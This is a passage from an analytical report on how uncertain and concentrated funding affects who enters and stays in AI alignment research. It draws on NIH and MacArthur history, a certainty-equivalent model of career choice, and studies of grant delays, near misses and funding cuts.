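Meanwhile, the field's total funding was growing faster than ever. Coefficient's commitments were on track to roughly triple in a year, and Longview hoped for similar growth. SFF gave $33–41 million a year from 2023 to 2025 and nearly doubled its 2025 total in 2026. Lightcone Commons increased the estimate for its first round from $15–25 million in July to about $45 million by November.

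Much of the new money goes to organisations in very large amounts. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. The LTFF made over 820 grants in its nine years, totalling just under $35 million, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant.

These organisations will hire people, so individuals will benefit as employees rather than as grantees. Several sources of funding that individuals and small research groups can apply for directly got worse during the same year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, accepted no applications for its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme. Schmidt Sciences, whose 2026 awards were running late, lost its head of AI safety in July and had not named a successor by November. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, made no grants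 from its AI Safety Fund in 2026 and seems to be winding it down. BlueDot's new grants offset some of these losses.

Even a funder with plenty of money may not provide a dependable income. Zhang and colleagues describe how the LTFF gave Logan Smith, an independent interpretability researcher, $40,000 every six months for two years. A researcher on six-month grants needs three renewals to complete two years. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting all three is 51%. A bigger budget would help such a researcher if the funder used it to make longer grants or approve more renewals, but not if the number of applicants grew as fast as the money.

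### The NIH doubling

Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, from about $13.7 billion to about $27 billion. Growth then almost stopped while research costs kept rising, so by 2007 the budget bought nearly a tenth less than in 2003. The success rate for research grant applications fell much further, from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006, which was lower than before the doubling.

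The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied the episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). During the boom, universities built laboratories and took on more young researchers, many of whom were ready to apply for their own grants just as the growth ended.

Long grants made the problem worse. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and makes four-year grants that each cost $1 million a year. In a steady state it funds 100 grants at a time, and each year 25 end and 25 new ones replace them. If its budget doubles overnight, it can make 125 new grants in the first year. In each of the next three years it can make only 25, because its budget stays at the new level and only 25 grants end. Anyone who trained for a job during the first year and applied in the second would face far worse odds. The NIH doubling took five years, which reduced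 this effect but did not remove it.

The share of the NIH's main research grants that went to people aged 35 or under fell from about a fifth in 1980 to a few percent by the mid-2000s. Much of that fall came before the NIH's budget doubled, so the boom and its end can't have caused all of it, but the extra money did not reverse it. Freeman and Van Reenen argued for steadier funding growth and more support for young researchers.

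If alignment funders pay for many more fellowships in 2026 and 2027 and then hold their budgets steady, the people they trained may find few new grants available, as NIH-funded researchers did. But we can't infer from the NIH case how many would leave. Biomedical researchers who lost grants had often spent a decade training for academic science, while many alignment researchers can take well-paid work at a technology company. The NIH's money also came from one public budget, which grew under a plan that scientists knew about for years. Alignment researchers depend on a few private donors, whose plans may change with the price of a company's shares.

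### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, used to provide between a third and a half of all foundation money for reducing the risks of nuclear weapons. In 2021 it decided to leave the field, after outside evaluators had doubted that its programme would reach its main goals, which concerned the material used to make the weapons. It made a last set of grants and ended its support in 2023, even though many people had become more worried about nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

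MacArthur left nuclear security because it thought it could do more good elsewhere, much as Good Ventures gave up some areas in 2024 and the LTFF's managers moved on in 2026. MacArthur still had money, and the field was no less important than before. A researcher who watches only a donor's wealth or the urgency of the problem could miss the risk of a funder leaving for this reason. This risk is serious for alignment, where Coefficient provides a larger share of the money than MacArthur did in nuclear security.

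MacArthur gave its grantees about two years to prepare, while the Future Fund's grantees had no warning. The extra time let organisations look for other donors and plan any cuts, but could not create another donor of MacArthur's size. Figures on foundation spending don't show how many analysts left or how many students chose another subject. Alignment researchers would probably have more alternatives if Coefficient withdrew, because AI companies employ many of them and new donors are entering the field. Those alternatives would be least useful to people whose work no company wants to pay for.

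## Why would uncertain funding change who enters?

Uncertain funding should keep out people who cannot afford a year without a grant, even when grants pay more on average than the job they would give up. It should also discourage people who dislike not knowing their chances of being funded. Studies of other workers find that people more willing to take risks tend to choose jobs with riskier pay. But the effect is modest, and the studies are a poor guide to how people with little to fall back on would choose.

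### A choice between a grant and a safe job

Suppose a researcher has to choose between a safe job and a year of alignment research for which a grant may or may not arrive. If it doesn't, they live on a fallback income from savings, family or other work. Economists compare a gamble like this with a salary by working out its certainty equivalent, the sure income that the person would find exactly as good as the gamble. The researcher enters if

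certainty equivalent of grant income + value placed on the work > outside option

A person's outside option is the best job or course they would otherwise take. The value they place on the work is how much pay they would give up each year to do it.

The certainty equivalent is lower for people with more risk aversion, who prefer a sure income to a gamble with the same average. A simple way to represent this is to score a yearly income c by the formula u(c) = −1/c. The score rises with income, but more and more slowly. Going from $15,000 to $30,000 adds more to it than any rise above $30,000 could. To find the certainty equivalent, one averages the scores of the possible outcomes and converts the result back into an income. For a grant G that arrives with probability p, and a fallback income F, this gives

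certainty equivalent = 1 / (p/G + (1 − p)/F)

Suppose a grant pays $80,000 with probability 0.7, a safe job pays $60,000, and people would enjoy both equally. For someone with $15,000 to fall back on if the grant fails, the probability-weighted harmonic mean of the grant's two outcomes, in thousands of dollars, is 1/(0.7/80 + 0.3/15) = 1/0.02875, or about 34.8.

| Fallback income | Chance of a grant | Average income | Certainty equivalent | Enters? |
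|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 0.7 | $74,000 | $72,700 | Yes |
| $15,000 | 0.7 | $60,500 | $34,800 | No |
| $15,000 | 0.9 | $73,500 | $55,800 | No |
| $15,000, raised to a guaranteed $40,000 | 0.7 | $68,000 | $61,500 | Yes |

A person with $60,000 to fall back on can't end up with less than the safe job pays, so they should enter however low their chance of funding. A person with $15,000 to fall back on would earn $500 more on average by entering than by taking the safe job, but would have a 30% chance of living on a quarter of the safe salary. They should enter only if their chance of funding is above 92%.

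Raising the odds to 0.9 therefore isn't quite enough, and it costs the funder an average of $16,000 more per applicant. Guaranteeing an income of $40,000 does make the gamble worth more than the safe job, and it costs an average of $7,500, because the funder adds $25,000 in 30% of cases. The guarantee works better because an extra dollar raises the score about 28 times as much at an income of $15,000 as at $80,000. A guarantee open to all applicants would attract people with no serious project, so a funder could sensibly offer it only to people it had already screened, for instance as bridge funding between grants.

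Larger grants are a poor substitute for a floor. Doubling the grant to $160,000 raises the certainty equivalent for the person with $15,000 to only $41,000, and no grant could raise it above $50,000.

That last result depends heavily on the formula, which assumes people are fairly cautious. The usual measure of caution, relative risk aversion, is 0 for someone who cares only about average income and 2 for someone who follows this formula. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. With a value of 1, the original gamble is worth $73,400 to the person with $60,000 to fall back on and $48,400 to the person with $15,000. The poorer person still takes the safe job, but odds of 83% or a grant of $160,000 would now change their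 mind.

The example also assumes that the researcher must turn down the safe job before hearing from the funder. Someone who applies while employed and resigns only after winning a grant avoids that gamble at first, but faces it when the grant runs out. A fellow whose stipend is about to end is in a worse position, because an employer may want an answer before the funder decides.

Fallback income depends partly on how quickly a person can get another job. An engineer who could return to a $60,000 job after three months without pay would earn $45,000 in a failed year, which makes the gamble worth about $64,900. That engineer needs enough savings for three months, not a year. A researcher from abroad who needs an employer to sponsor a visa may not be able to stay in the country to look for another job.

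Uncertainty matters less than the level of pay for people with very well-paid alternatives. If the safe job pays $200,000, the person with $60,000 to fall back on would have to value alignment research at $127,300 a year to enter, and the person with $15,000 would have to value it at $165,200. Even with a guaranteed $80,000, both would earn $120,000 less than in the safe job. More dependable grants would make the most difference to people choosing between alignment research and a job with similar pay, such as a postdoctoral position.

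### When the odds are unknown

Opacity can keep people out even if the funder's budget and decisions stay the same. Suppose a researcher has a fallback of $40,000. If they know the odds of funding are 0.7, the gamble is worth $61,500 and they enter. If they fear the odds are 0.4, it is worth $50,000 and they take the safe job.

This researcher may have guessed wrong. Ambiguity aversion, by contrast, is a dislike of unknown odds in themselves. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg made famous, people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer the known mix whichever colour they bet on, although the unknown mix can't offer worse than even odds on both colours.

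Now suppose the researcher thinks the chance of a grant is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1. The average is 0.7, so someone without ambiguity aversion would enter. An ambiguity-averse person gives more weight to the bad case. In this example, raising its weight from 50% to 56% is enough to make the safe job more attractive, so even a mild dislike of unknown odds can decide a close choice.

Publishing the odds would persuade that person to enter if the true figure were 0.7, but it would deter others if the figure were lower than they had imagined. Several AI safety funders have accepted fewer than 8% of applicants, and at 8% the gamble is worth only $41,700 to someone with a $40,000 fallback. Newcomers who learned the odds before quitting their jobs would be better off, though fewer of them might enter the field.

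Evidence that ambiguity aversion affects real careers is thin. A master's thesis, *Job-related Decisions under Uncertainty* (2016), found that ambiguity-averse Americans were less likely to be self-employed, but found no such link using broader measures of attitudes to ambiguity. Findings on investing are also mixed. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices* describes research by the economist Olivia Mitchell and three colleagues in which most people were ambiguity averse, but the strength of their aversion did not significantly predict whether they held the investments studied. People who saw less ambiguity in an investment were more likely to hold it.

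If careers work the same way, funders could do more by making the odds clearer than by looking for applicants who tolerate unclear odds. But investors may see less ambiguity in an asset because they own it and have learned about it, just as past grantees know more about a funder than strangers do.

### A career of short grants

Looking at only one year understates the risk of living on grants. Someone on six-month grants, with an 80% chance of each renewal, has a 51% chance of getting through two years without a gap, but only a 33% chance of getting through three, which takes five renewals. With year-long grants and the same renewal rate, three years takes only two renewals, so the chance is 64%. A funder giving six-month grants would have to approve about 91% of renewals to offer the same security.

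These figures assume that renewals are independent, which is too pessimistic if some researchers are much stronger than others. Suppose four researchers in five always win renewals and the fifth never does. The average renewal rate at the first attempt is still 80%, but now 80% of researchers get through three years without a gap, rather than 33%. A researcher who doesn't yet know which group they belong to faces a 20% risk of losing the first renewal, but if they win it, they will win the later ones too.

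In a field with few large donors, applying to a second or third funder gives a researcher less protection than it seems to, because funders can be linked. A researcher who applies to three funders, each with an independent 50% chance of saying yes, has an 88% chance of getting at least one grant. If all three depend on the same donor and cut back in the same month, that chance could be close to 50%.

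Savings also run out. Suppose a researcher's $40,000 fallback consists of $15,000 a year from part-time work and $25,000 in the bank. In the first year they should enter, since the gamble is worth $61,500 to them. If the grant doesn't come and they spend the savings, the same gamble is worth $34,800 the next year, and they should leave, even if their odds and their interest in the work haven't changed.

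### Do people choose work by their attitude to risk?

If the model is right, people who are more willing to take risks should be more common in work with uncertain pay. *Cross-sectional Earnings Risk and Occupational Sorting* (Bonin, Dohmen and colleagues, 2006) tested this on about 3,600 German men aged 25 to 55 in full-time jobs, who had rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. For each occupation, the economists measured how much pay varied after accounting for schooling, experience and similar factors. Men who were more willing to take risks tended to work in occupations where this variation was larger.

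The link was weak and statistically insignificant among the least experienced quarter of the men, those with up to 15 years of potential work experience. It was strongest in mid-career. People may need years to learn what suits them, and young workers may have good reason to try a risky occupation, because they can stay if they turn out to be good at it and leave if they don't. Most people who enter alignment research are probably in the least experienced group. The study also excluded men without full-time jobs, so it measured the risk of earning less than one's colleagues, which is milder than the risk of earning nothing.

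In an experiment reported in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting* (Dohmen and Falk, 2011), 360 students in Bonn chose between a fixed payment and a variable one before spending ten minutes multiplying numbers in their heads. The variable option was pay per correct answer for one group, half of what a pair of students earned together for another, and a tournament in which the better of two players took the whole prize for the third.

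Each extra point on the 0-to-10 risk scale raised the chance of choosing pay per answer by about 5 percentage points and the chance of choosing the tournament by about 9, but had no effect on the choice of shared pay. A grant competition is most like the tournament, because losers get nothing and entrants can't know how good their rivals will be. In the pay-per-answer group, attitudes to risk mattered more for students whose speed made the two options about equally attractive. Uncertain grants should likewise matter most to people who are undecided about alignment research.

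The choice of pay also changed the mix of men and women. Across the three groups, 70% of men and 46% of women chose variable pay. The difference became statistically insignificant once Dohmen and Falk controlled for speed at the task and attitudes to risk. An organisation with unpredictable pay could therefore attract fewer women without treating any applicant differently. But the stakes were low, as the students earned about €21 on average.

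The closest comparison with alignment research comes from technology startups. In *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?*, Roach and Sauermann (2022) followed 2,394 science and engineering PhDs from US universities into their first industry research jobs. About 12% joined startups (firms up to five years old with no more than 50 employees). The students stated their preferences before taking these jobs, so the jobs could not have shaped their answers.

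Graduates whose risk tolerance was one standard deviation higher were 15% more likely to join a startup, enough to raise a 12% chance to about 14%. Interest in the work made a much bigger difference. The share who joined a startup was about 24% among those who had wanted to, 27% among those who had wanted to found a company, and 7.5% among those who had preferred an established firm. Those who joined startups also started on about 17% less pay than similar graduates at established firms.

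That pay cut gives a rough idea of how much people might value the work. If a newcomer to alignment research would give up 17% of the $60,000 salary, or $10,200, the gamble needs to be worth only $49,800 to them. At odds of 0.7, a fallback of about $26,500 would be enough for them to enter, compared with $37,900 for someone who didn't especially value the work. The person with $15,000 would still stay out. Some alignment researchers believe their work could help prevent a catastrophe and may be willing to give up far more than 17%.

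### Taste for risk and ability to bear it

Everyone in the invented example has the same attitude to risk, and only their fallback incomes differ. Someone who saw which of them entered might wrongly conclude that the entrants were more willing to take risks.

Surveys can measure people's willingness to take risks separately from their ability to afford them. Roach and Sauermann asked students whether they would prefer a sure $1,000 or a 50% chance of $2,000, and how strongly. A student might take that gamble and still be unable to go six months without pay. Few of the graduates in the study faced this problem. Among those who answered questions about their job search, nearly all had applied to an established firm, and 95% of these applicants had received an offer. The startups also paid salaries. The study is therefore better evidence about people who can afford risk than about people who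 can't.

Visa restrictions seem to have kept many foreign graduates out of riskier careers they wanted. *Are Foreign STEM PhDs More Entrepreneurial?* drew on a survey of over 5,600 foreign and American doctoral students at US universities. The foreign students were more likely to say that they intended to found or join a startup, but less likely to do so in their first job in industry. Roach and Sauermann likewise found that graduates who needed a visa were less likely to join startups.

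Even where money isn't an obstacle, attitudes to risk may explain less about who enters than people expect. *Risk Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (2017) calls the earlier evidence on whether entrepreneurs differ from other people in their attitudes to risk "rather mixed". In Roach and Sauermann's survey, students who wanted startup careers were no more tolerant of risk than those who wanted established firms, but they cared more about autonomy and less about pay.

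A funder that loses applicants needs to know whether unclear odds or a lack of savings is deterring them. Publishing the odds might be enough to reassure a cautious person with savings who had imagined worse, but a person without savings still could not afford a year without funding.

### Does uncertainty select for commitment?

Some uncertainty might be useful. A funder can't see directly how much applicants care about alignment research, but people who give up a safe job for an uncertain grant have shown that they care a lot. Dohmen and Falk argue more generally that employers can use pay schemes to attract people with traits that are hard to observe when hiring.

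Their experiment supports this for ability. In a five-minute trial, students who later chose pay per answer solved an average of 27 problems, compared with 14 for those who later chose the fixed payment. The startup study is consistent with this. About 18% of graduates from the most highly ranked quarter of departments joined startups, compared with 9% from the lowest quarter, and the top group accepted a larger pay cut (21% compared with 13%). ProMarket (2018) reports that researchers at established firms had 30% to 50% fewer patents than those at startups. Differences in motives explained a significant part of the gap, and the most important by far was startup employees' greater tolerance for risk.

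However, people with less to fall back on need more commitment to enter when funding is uncertain. At odds of 0.7, the person with $15,000 enters only if they value the work at more than $25,200 a year. The person with $60,000 would enter even if they disliked the work, as long as $12,700 a year would make up for it. A newcomer without savings who would sacrifice $20,000 a year for alignment research therefore stays out, while a well-off person with no special interest in it enters. Entering is a good sign of commitment only among people with similar fallbacks and alternatives.

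A modest but certain salary would be a better test. If a funder guaranteed $45,000, anyone with a $60,000 alternative would have to value the work itself at $15,000 a year or more to accept, whatever their fallback. The funder would also spend less than the $56,000 that the uncertain grant costs on average. This test would favor people with family money, who may hardly notice the lower pay, but nobody would have to live on $15,000 for a year.

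The evidence on ability applies to alignment research only if applicants can judge their own chances. The students in Bonn had already tried the task and seen how many problems they could solve. Newcomers to alignment research have much less information about their chances, and their success may depend on when they apply, as it did when the Long-Term Future Fund raised and lowered its funding bar in 2023. Dohmen and Falk note that if luck matters enough in a tournament, everyone enters, so you can't infer anything about people's ability from their choice to enter.

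Uncertainty can also attract overconfident people. Equally fast students were about 3 percentage points more likely to enter the tournament for each place higher they ranked themselves in a session of twenty. A funder that hides its odds gives applicants less reason to correct an inflated opinion of their work.

Startups also got able employees partly by choosing among applicants. Roach and Sauermann found that graduates of highly ranked departments were no more likely than others to apply to startups, but were more likely to receive an offer once they applied. A funder with enough good applicants can likewise choose the best without making their income uncertain. The patent figures don't show whether risk-tolerant people do better research or choose projects that are easier to patent, and patents are a poor measure of success in alignment.

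The commitment argument is most convincing for a short first trial, such as a three-month stipend for people who can return to their old jobs. They risk little, and they find out whether they are good at the work before risking more. By a fifth renewal, a researcher has already shown commitment through years of work that the funder can read, and another uncertain wait mostly tests whether they have enough savings to get through it.

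## What happens to researchers when a grant is late or refused?

A late grant can cause junior researchers to leave their field even when the money eventually arrives. Researchers who narrowly miss a grant are less likely to apply for the next one, and some never return to the same funder. One study found that those who persist write more influential papers than narrow winners, but this may be because researchers whose work went badly had stopped applying.

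### When the money is late

The R01 is the main grant of the NIH, the US funder of medical research. It usually supports a laboratory for four or five years, after which the head of the lab must apply to renew it. Only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year. Tham, Staudt and colleagues studied what happened to a lab's staff when a successful renewal came late, in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024). They left out labs that lost their grant altogether. About a fifth of the R01s renewed between 2005 and 2018 had a gap of more than 30 days between the old funding and the new, and the median length of these gaps was 88 days.

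Payment records from 33 universities showed who worked in each lab, and tax records showed where they worked afterwards and what they earned. The main sample was about 4,200 people in 600 labs that had only one R01 grant.

Staff in interrupted labs might have differed from other staff all along, so Tham and colleagues compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. In labs without a gap, the share of people with no US earnings rose from 4.2% in the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years after. In interrupted labs, the share rose by about 3 percentage points more. Tham and colleagues call this an increase of almost 40% because they compare it with the 8-point rise in labs without a gap. It is about a quarter of the 12.3% share.

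The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the delay. They had followed similar trends for the previous five years, and the interrupted labs had, if anything, published more. Labs that had to resubmit their application were more likely to have a funding gap, which might mean that their projects were weaker, but accounting for resubmissions barely changed the result. The best evidence comes from another 13,500 people in labs with two or more R01s, where delays had no detectable effect on whether people stayed employed. If delays were merely a sign of a badly run lab, these people should have been affected too.

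About half of the people whom delays pushed out of US work were missing from the 2020 census, so they had probably left the country. The rest were either in the US without paid work or had left and come back. Few seem to have continued research elsewhere. People who published nothing in a given year accounted for 2.6 points of the 3-point rise. Some may never have published much, since the sample includes technicians and undergraduates, but the pattern was even stronger among postdocs and graduate students.

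| Staff of labs with one R01 | People | Rise in share not working in the US | Change in earnings of those who stayed in US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdocs and graduate students | 1,300 | 6.1 points | −20% |
| Other staff | 2,000 | 2.6 points | −34% |
| Faculty | 900 | 0.3 points (not significant) | −5% (not significant) |
| Everyone | 4,200 | 3.0 points | −20% |

The estimate for postdocs and graduate students is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 11 points. But it makes sense that they suffered more than faculty, because many professors have permanent contracts, while postdocs usually have temporary ones that depend on the grant. Universities often promise graduate students teaching work if research money runs out, so postdocs may account for most of the effect, though the study doesn't separate the two groups.

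Among people who stayed in US work, staff of interrupted labs were more likely than staff of uninterrupted labs to start a new job at a university, but no more likely to start one at a company. Tham and colleagues interpret the lower pay and the extra moves as signs of a less stable academic career. The earnings figures are less reliable than the employment figures because they cover only the 3,400 people who earned something in the US every year, and the delays affected who was in that group.

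Delays also made people leave universities sooner. At first, staff of interrupted labs were about 5 percentage points less likely to work at a US university than staff of uninterrupted labs, but within two years enough of the second group had left to close the gap. Only the difference in how many people had any job in the US lasted.

In an earlier study, *Science, Interrupted*, Tham (2020) found that interrupted labs with one R01 spent 26% less than other labs in an average month over the two years around the expiry date, and 94% less in the worst month. They began cutting spending before the old grant ended and caught up about nine months after it expired. Labs with a second R01 kept their spending steady because they could move salaries from one grant to the other, but they too paid somewhat fewer people.

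Universities sometimes lend or give labs money to cover a funding gap. Tham and colleagues interviewed six lab heads, who said these sums were usually too small to keep staff. One lost a technician who had found another job by the time the money came. Another had to warn staff six months ahead if their funding wasn't secure, so people might leave even if no gap followed. The study compares labs with and without gaps, so it misses such departures and probably understates the total effect of uncertainty.

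Short funding gaps seemed to do more harm than long ones. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the share not working in the US by 4.5 percentage points, while longer gaps raised it by a statistically insignificant 1.1 points. The difference could be due to chance, but a funder shouldn't assume that paying two months late is harmless.

These delays account for only about 5% of the people in the sample who were not working in the US. That is still a lot for a problem that a funder could fix by paying on time, and most of the people affected had no control over the renewal.

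### Comparing near misses with narrow winners

A refusal is harder to study than a delay, because refused applicants tend to have weaker proposals and might have done worse anyway. Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 100 and funds every one that gets at least 80. Applicants who scored 79 and 80 are much alike, and a different reviewer could easily have reversed their scores. If later careers improve sharply between 79 and 80 instead of gradually as scores rise, the grant is probably the cause. This method, which economists call regression discontinuity, compares near misses, who scored just below the line, with narrow winners just above it, so it provides little evidence about applicants who scored far below it.

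In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren analyzed all applications for R01s and NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000. Winning either led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a rise of 7% for R01 holders and 20% for postdoctoral fellows. An R01 was worth roughly $1.7 million, so one extra paper is a small return. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that applicants who were refused an NIH grant often found money elsewhere. If so, a refusal matters less in a field with many independent funders.

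A refusal reduced later funding much more in the Netherlands. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) followed recent PhDs who had applied for a Veni, a Dutch grant worth €250,000. The title refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. The same funder offers a larger grant, the Vidi, to mid-career researchers.

| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Near misses |
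|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won a Veni grant received about €180,000 more from the main later grants than those who narrowly missed one. Yet the Veni did not visibly increase winners' publications or citations. The earlier win may have impressed reviewers, or it may have given winners more time to write a good second proposal.

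Near misses applied for the mid-career grant less often than narrow winners, which explains somewhere between 30% and 50% of the 16-point gap, assuming that the people who held back were about as good as those who applied. Among applicants, about 44% of narrow winners and 25% of near misses succeeded. If near misses had applied as often as winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won, closing 5 points of the gap. Using the winners' success rate instead gives about 8 points.

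Bol and colleagues found that leaving academia or moving abroad didn't explain why fewer of the near misses applied again. They had stayed and chosen not to compete, perhaps because they were discouraged or lacked the resources to prepare another bid. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants exactly how close they came, so that near misses don't conclude they have no chance.

A much larger study by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), based in London, found the same general pattern in more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in four countries. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’*, early winners did better later mostly because they applied more often, and reviewers' preference for past winners mattered less. If that is right, encouraging applicants who narrowly missed out to reapply could achieve more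 than hiding applicants' past grants from reviewers.

British evidence also links early awards to later funding. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied 814 people who reached the final stage of selection for an early-career award from the UK's Medical Research Council. The half who won went on to receive significantly more research income than those who didn't, but overall they didn't publish more or attract more citations. Among women, winners were cited more than non-winners.

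Stavropoulou and Viney had no sharp cut-off to use, so they weighted applicants to make winners and losers match on age, past publications and other recorded traits. This can't correct for anything the council noticed but didn't record. They also dropped the 45 refused finalists, about a tenth of the total, who had won a similar award from another funder. That helps isolate the effect of having no award at all, but it overstates the effect of a refusal by one funder on the average applicant.

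### Do near misses who persist do better?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed an R01 grant with 561 who narrowly won one. They applied between 1990 and 2005, and all had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The two groups looked similar beforehand on 11 measures, including publications, citations and the standing of their institutions.

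A near miss led to a 12.6% chance that a researcher neither applied for nor won another NIH grant in the next ten years. Some of these researchers may have continued their work with other funding or at a company, so the figure doesn't measure how many left science.

Winning a first grant didn't guarantee a lasting career either. In *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, Haggerty and Fenton (2018) followed 1,496 scientists who won their first R01 or an equivalent grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By the end of 2016, 43% had not won another. In NIH data, first-time winners drop out fastest four to five years after the award, when a first grant usually runs out.

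The near misses who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as the narrow winners, despite receiving $290,000 less from the NIH on average over the first five years. In that period, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for narrow winners. The gap persisted over the following five years.

There are two main explanations. The setback may have made people work harder or taught them something. Or it may have screened out weaker or less determined scientists, leaving a stronger group without improving anyone.

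To test the second explanation, Wang and colleagues compared the people who stayed in each group and found no difference in their records before the decision. They also removed some of the least successful narrow winners, until the same share remained in both groups. The near misses still outperformed the narrow winners, so Wang and colleagues concluded that screening alone couldn't explain the gap.

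Wang and colleagues also looked for changes in behaviour that might explain the near misses' success. Near misses were slightly more likely to move into fashionable topics, but this didn't explain their success, and neither did new collaborators, changes of research direction or moves to other institutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra effort or determination may be responsible, though their data can't measure either.

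These tests would miss screening that happens after the decision. Suppose 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses have identical records before the decision, and 40 people in each group will write an influential paper whatever the funder decides. Sixty winners apply again regardless of how their work is going, and 24 of them (40%) have written an influential paper. Only 50 near misses apply again, but they are mostly people whose work has gone well, and 35 of them (70%) have written one. Removing the ten least successful winners raises the winners' share to 24 out of 50, or 48%. The near misses are still far ahead, even though the refusal improved nobody's work.

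RoRI thinks something like this probably explains the result. Its study found a similar advantage for near misses who reapplied, but little robust evidence of it across funders. In the published peer reviews of the full paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, one reviewer points out that the advantage seems to come from only one of the six funders. Another notes that it appeared when the researchers looked five years ahead but not ten, and suggests that winners may be cited less at first because many early-career awards require them to start a new line of research.

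The Dutch results also favour screening. Bol and colleagues measured the publications and citations of all applicants near the funding cutoff, including those who never applied again, and found no difference between those just above it and those just below. If refusal made people better researchers, near misses as a group should have done better than narrow winners, unless those who gave up did correspondingly worse.

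The replication is an imperfect test because it could only follow people who returned to the same funder. But the evidence that a near miss reduces later applications is much stronger than the evidence that it improves anyone's research. A funder therefore shouldn't count on harsh selection to produce better researchers. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against deliberately creating obstacles for junior scientists, since a setback can benefit only those who stay in science.

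### Large cuts

A postdoc whose lab runs out of money can often move to another lab, and a refused applicant can try another funder. A cut across a whole field removes many of these options at once. It may also change what researchers produce. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina et al., 2023) traces the effects of federal funding shocks on university patents, new companies and publications.

The US government cut funding for biomedical research in 2025. *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, counted 12,588 NIH grants that year, compared with an annual average of 16,099 over the previous ten years. The NIH awarded 24% fewer R01s than expected. The government also cancelled more than 2,200 grants worth $3.8 billion in total.

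In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 biomedical doctoral students and postdocs in March 2025, soon after the changes began. They were already studying how labs were managed, and postdocs kept bringing up worries about funding. Respondents described how they saw their future at the time and how they had seen it six months earlier.

| Answer | Six months earlier, as recalled | March 2025 |
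|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the US | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied or neutral about having pursued a PhD | 92% | 76% |

People who are upset may remember the past as better than it was, and Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) describes a check for this. About a quarter of the respondents had answered the question about their PhD before the end of 2024, and their recollections matched their earlier answers. The check covered satisfaction but not the two questions about staying.

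The low response rate is a bigger problem. The researchers contacted more than 13,000 people, and only about 7% replied. Those most worried about their careers may have been the most eager to answer. If nobody who ignored the survey had changed their mind, the share planning to stay in academia would have fallen by only about 1.5 percentage points. The true drop is probably much larger, but the survey can't show how much larger.

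Many scientists think about leaving even in ordinary times. The National Academy of Medicine's *Sustaining the Biomedical Workforce* reports a survey from summer 2024, before the cuts, in which 49% of 260 respondents had considered leaving their careers as physician-scientists, who both treat patients and do research. A *Nature* survey cited by ITIF found that more than 75% of US-based scientists were considering leaving the country, but there is no earlier figure to show how much of that was new. Azoulay and colleagues' survey does allow a comparison, because they asked the same people about an earlier and a later date.

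Some changes appear in admissions and visa figures as well as in surveys. Agarwal reports in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* that uncertain federal funding led to a 15% fall in doctoral admissions at major US research universities, and that the government issued a third fewer visas to international students in 2025. Neither figure measures how many prospective students were deterred, because universities decide how many students to admit and the government was also tightening its visa rules.

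There is much less evidence on how many scientists have actually left. Sadun told the Harvard Gazette that she knew several who had already moved, but that people don't always act on their intentions, and she left the question to future research. A reliable count could take years. The study of late R01s, for example, appeared in 2024 but used tax records up to 2018 and the 2020 census.

### How far the findings apply to other fields

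An independent alignment researcher with one grant is in some ways like a postdoc in a lab with one R01, since both lose their income if the money is late. But the postdoc's university may have other labs that are hiring, while the independent researcher has no employer. The fellows who waited for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 also didn't know whether they would ever be paid. Every lab in the NIH study eventually got its money, although nobody in the lab could be sure of that while waiting.

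Staff of biomedical labs whose funding was interrupted tended to earn less afterwards. Alignment researchers who can move to a technology company are less likely to lose income. A delay might still lead them to leave the field, perhaps sooner than biomedical staff would, because people leave more readily when they have a good job offer than when they face unemployment.

A second R01 helped labs when one renewal was late because the two grants ended at different times. Both grants came from the NIH, so the second would have helped much less if the NIH had cut its whole budget. A small alignment organisation could protect itself from late payments in the same way by asking a single donor for two overlapping grants. It would need a second, unconnected donor to protect itself against the first one leaving.

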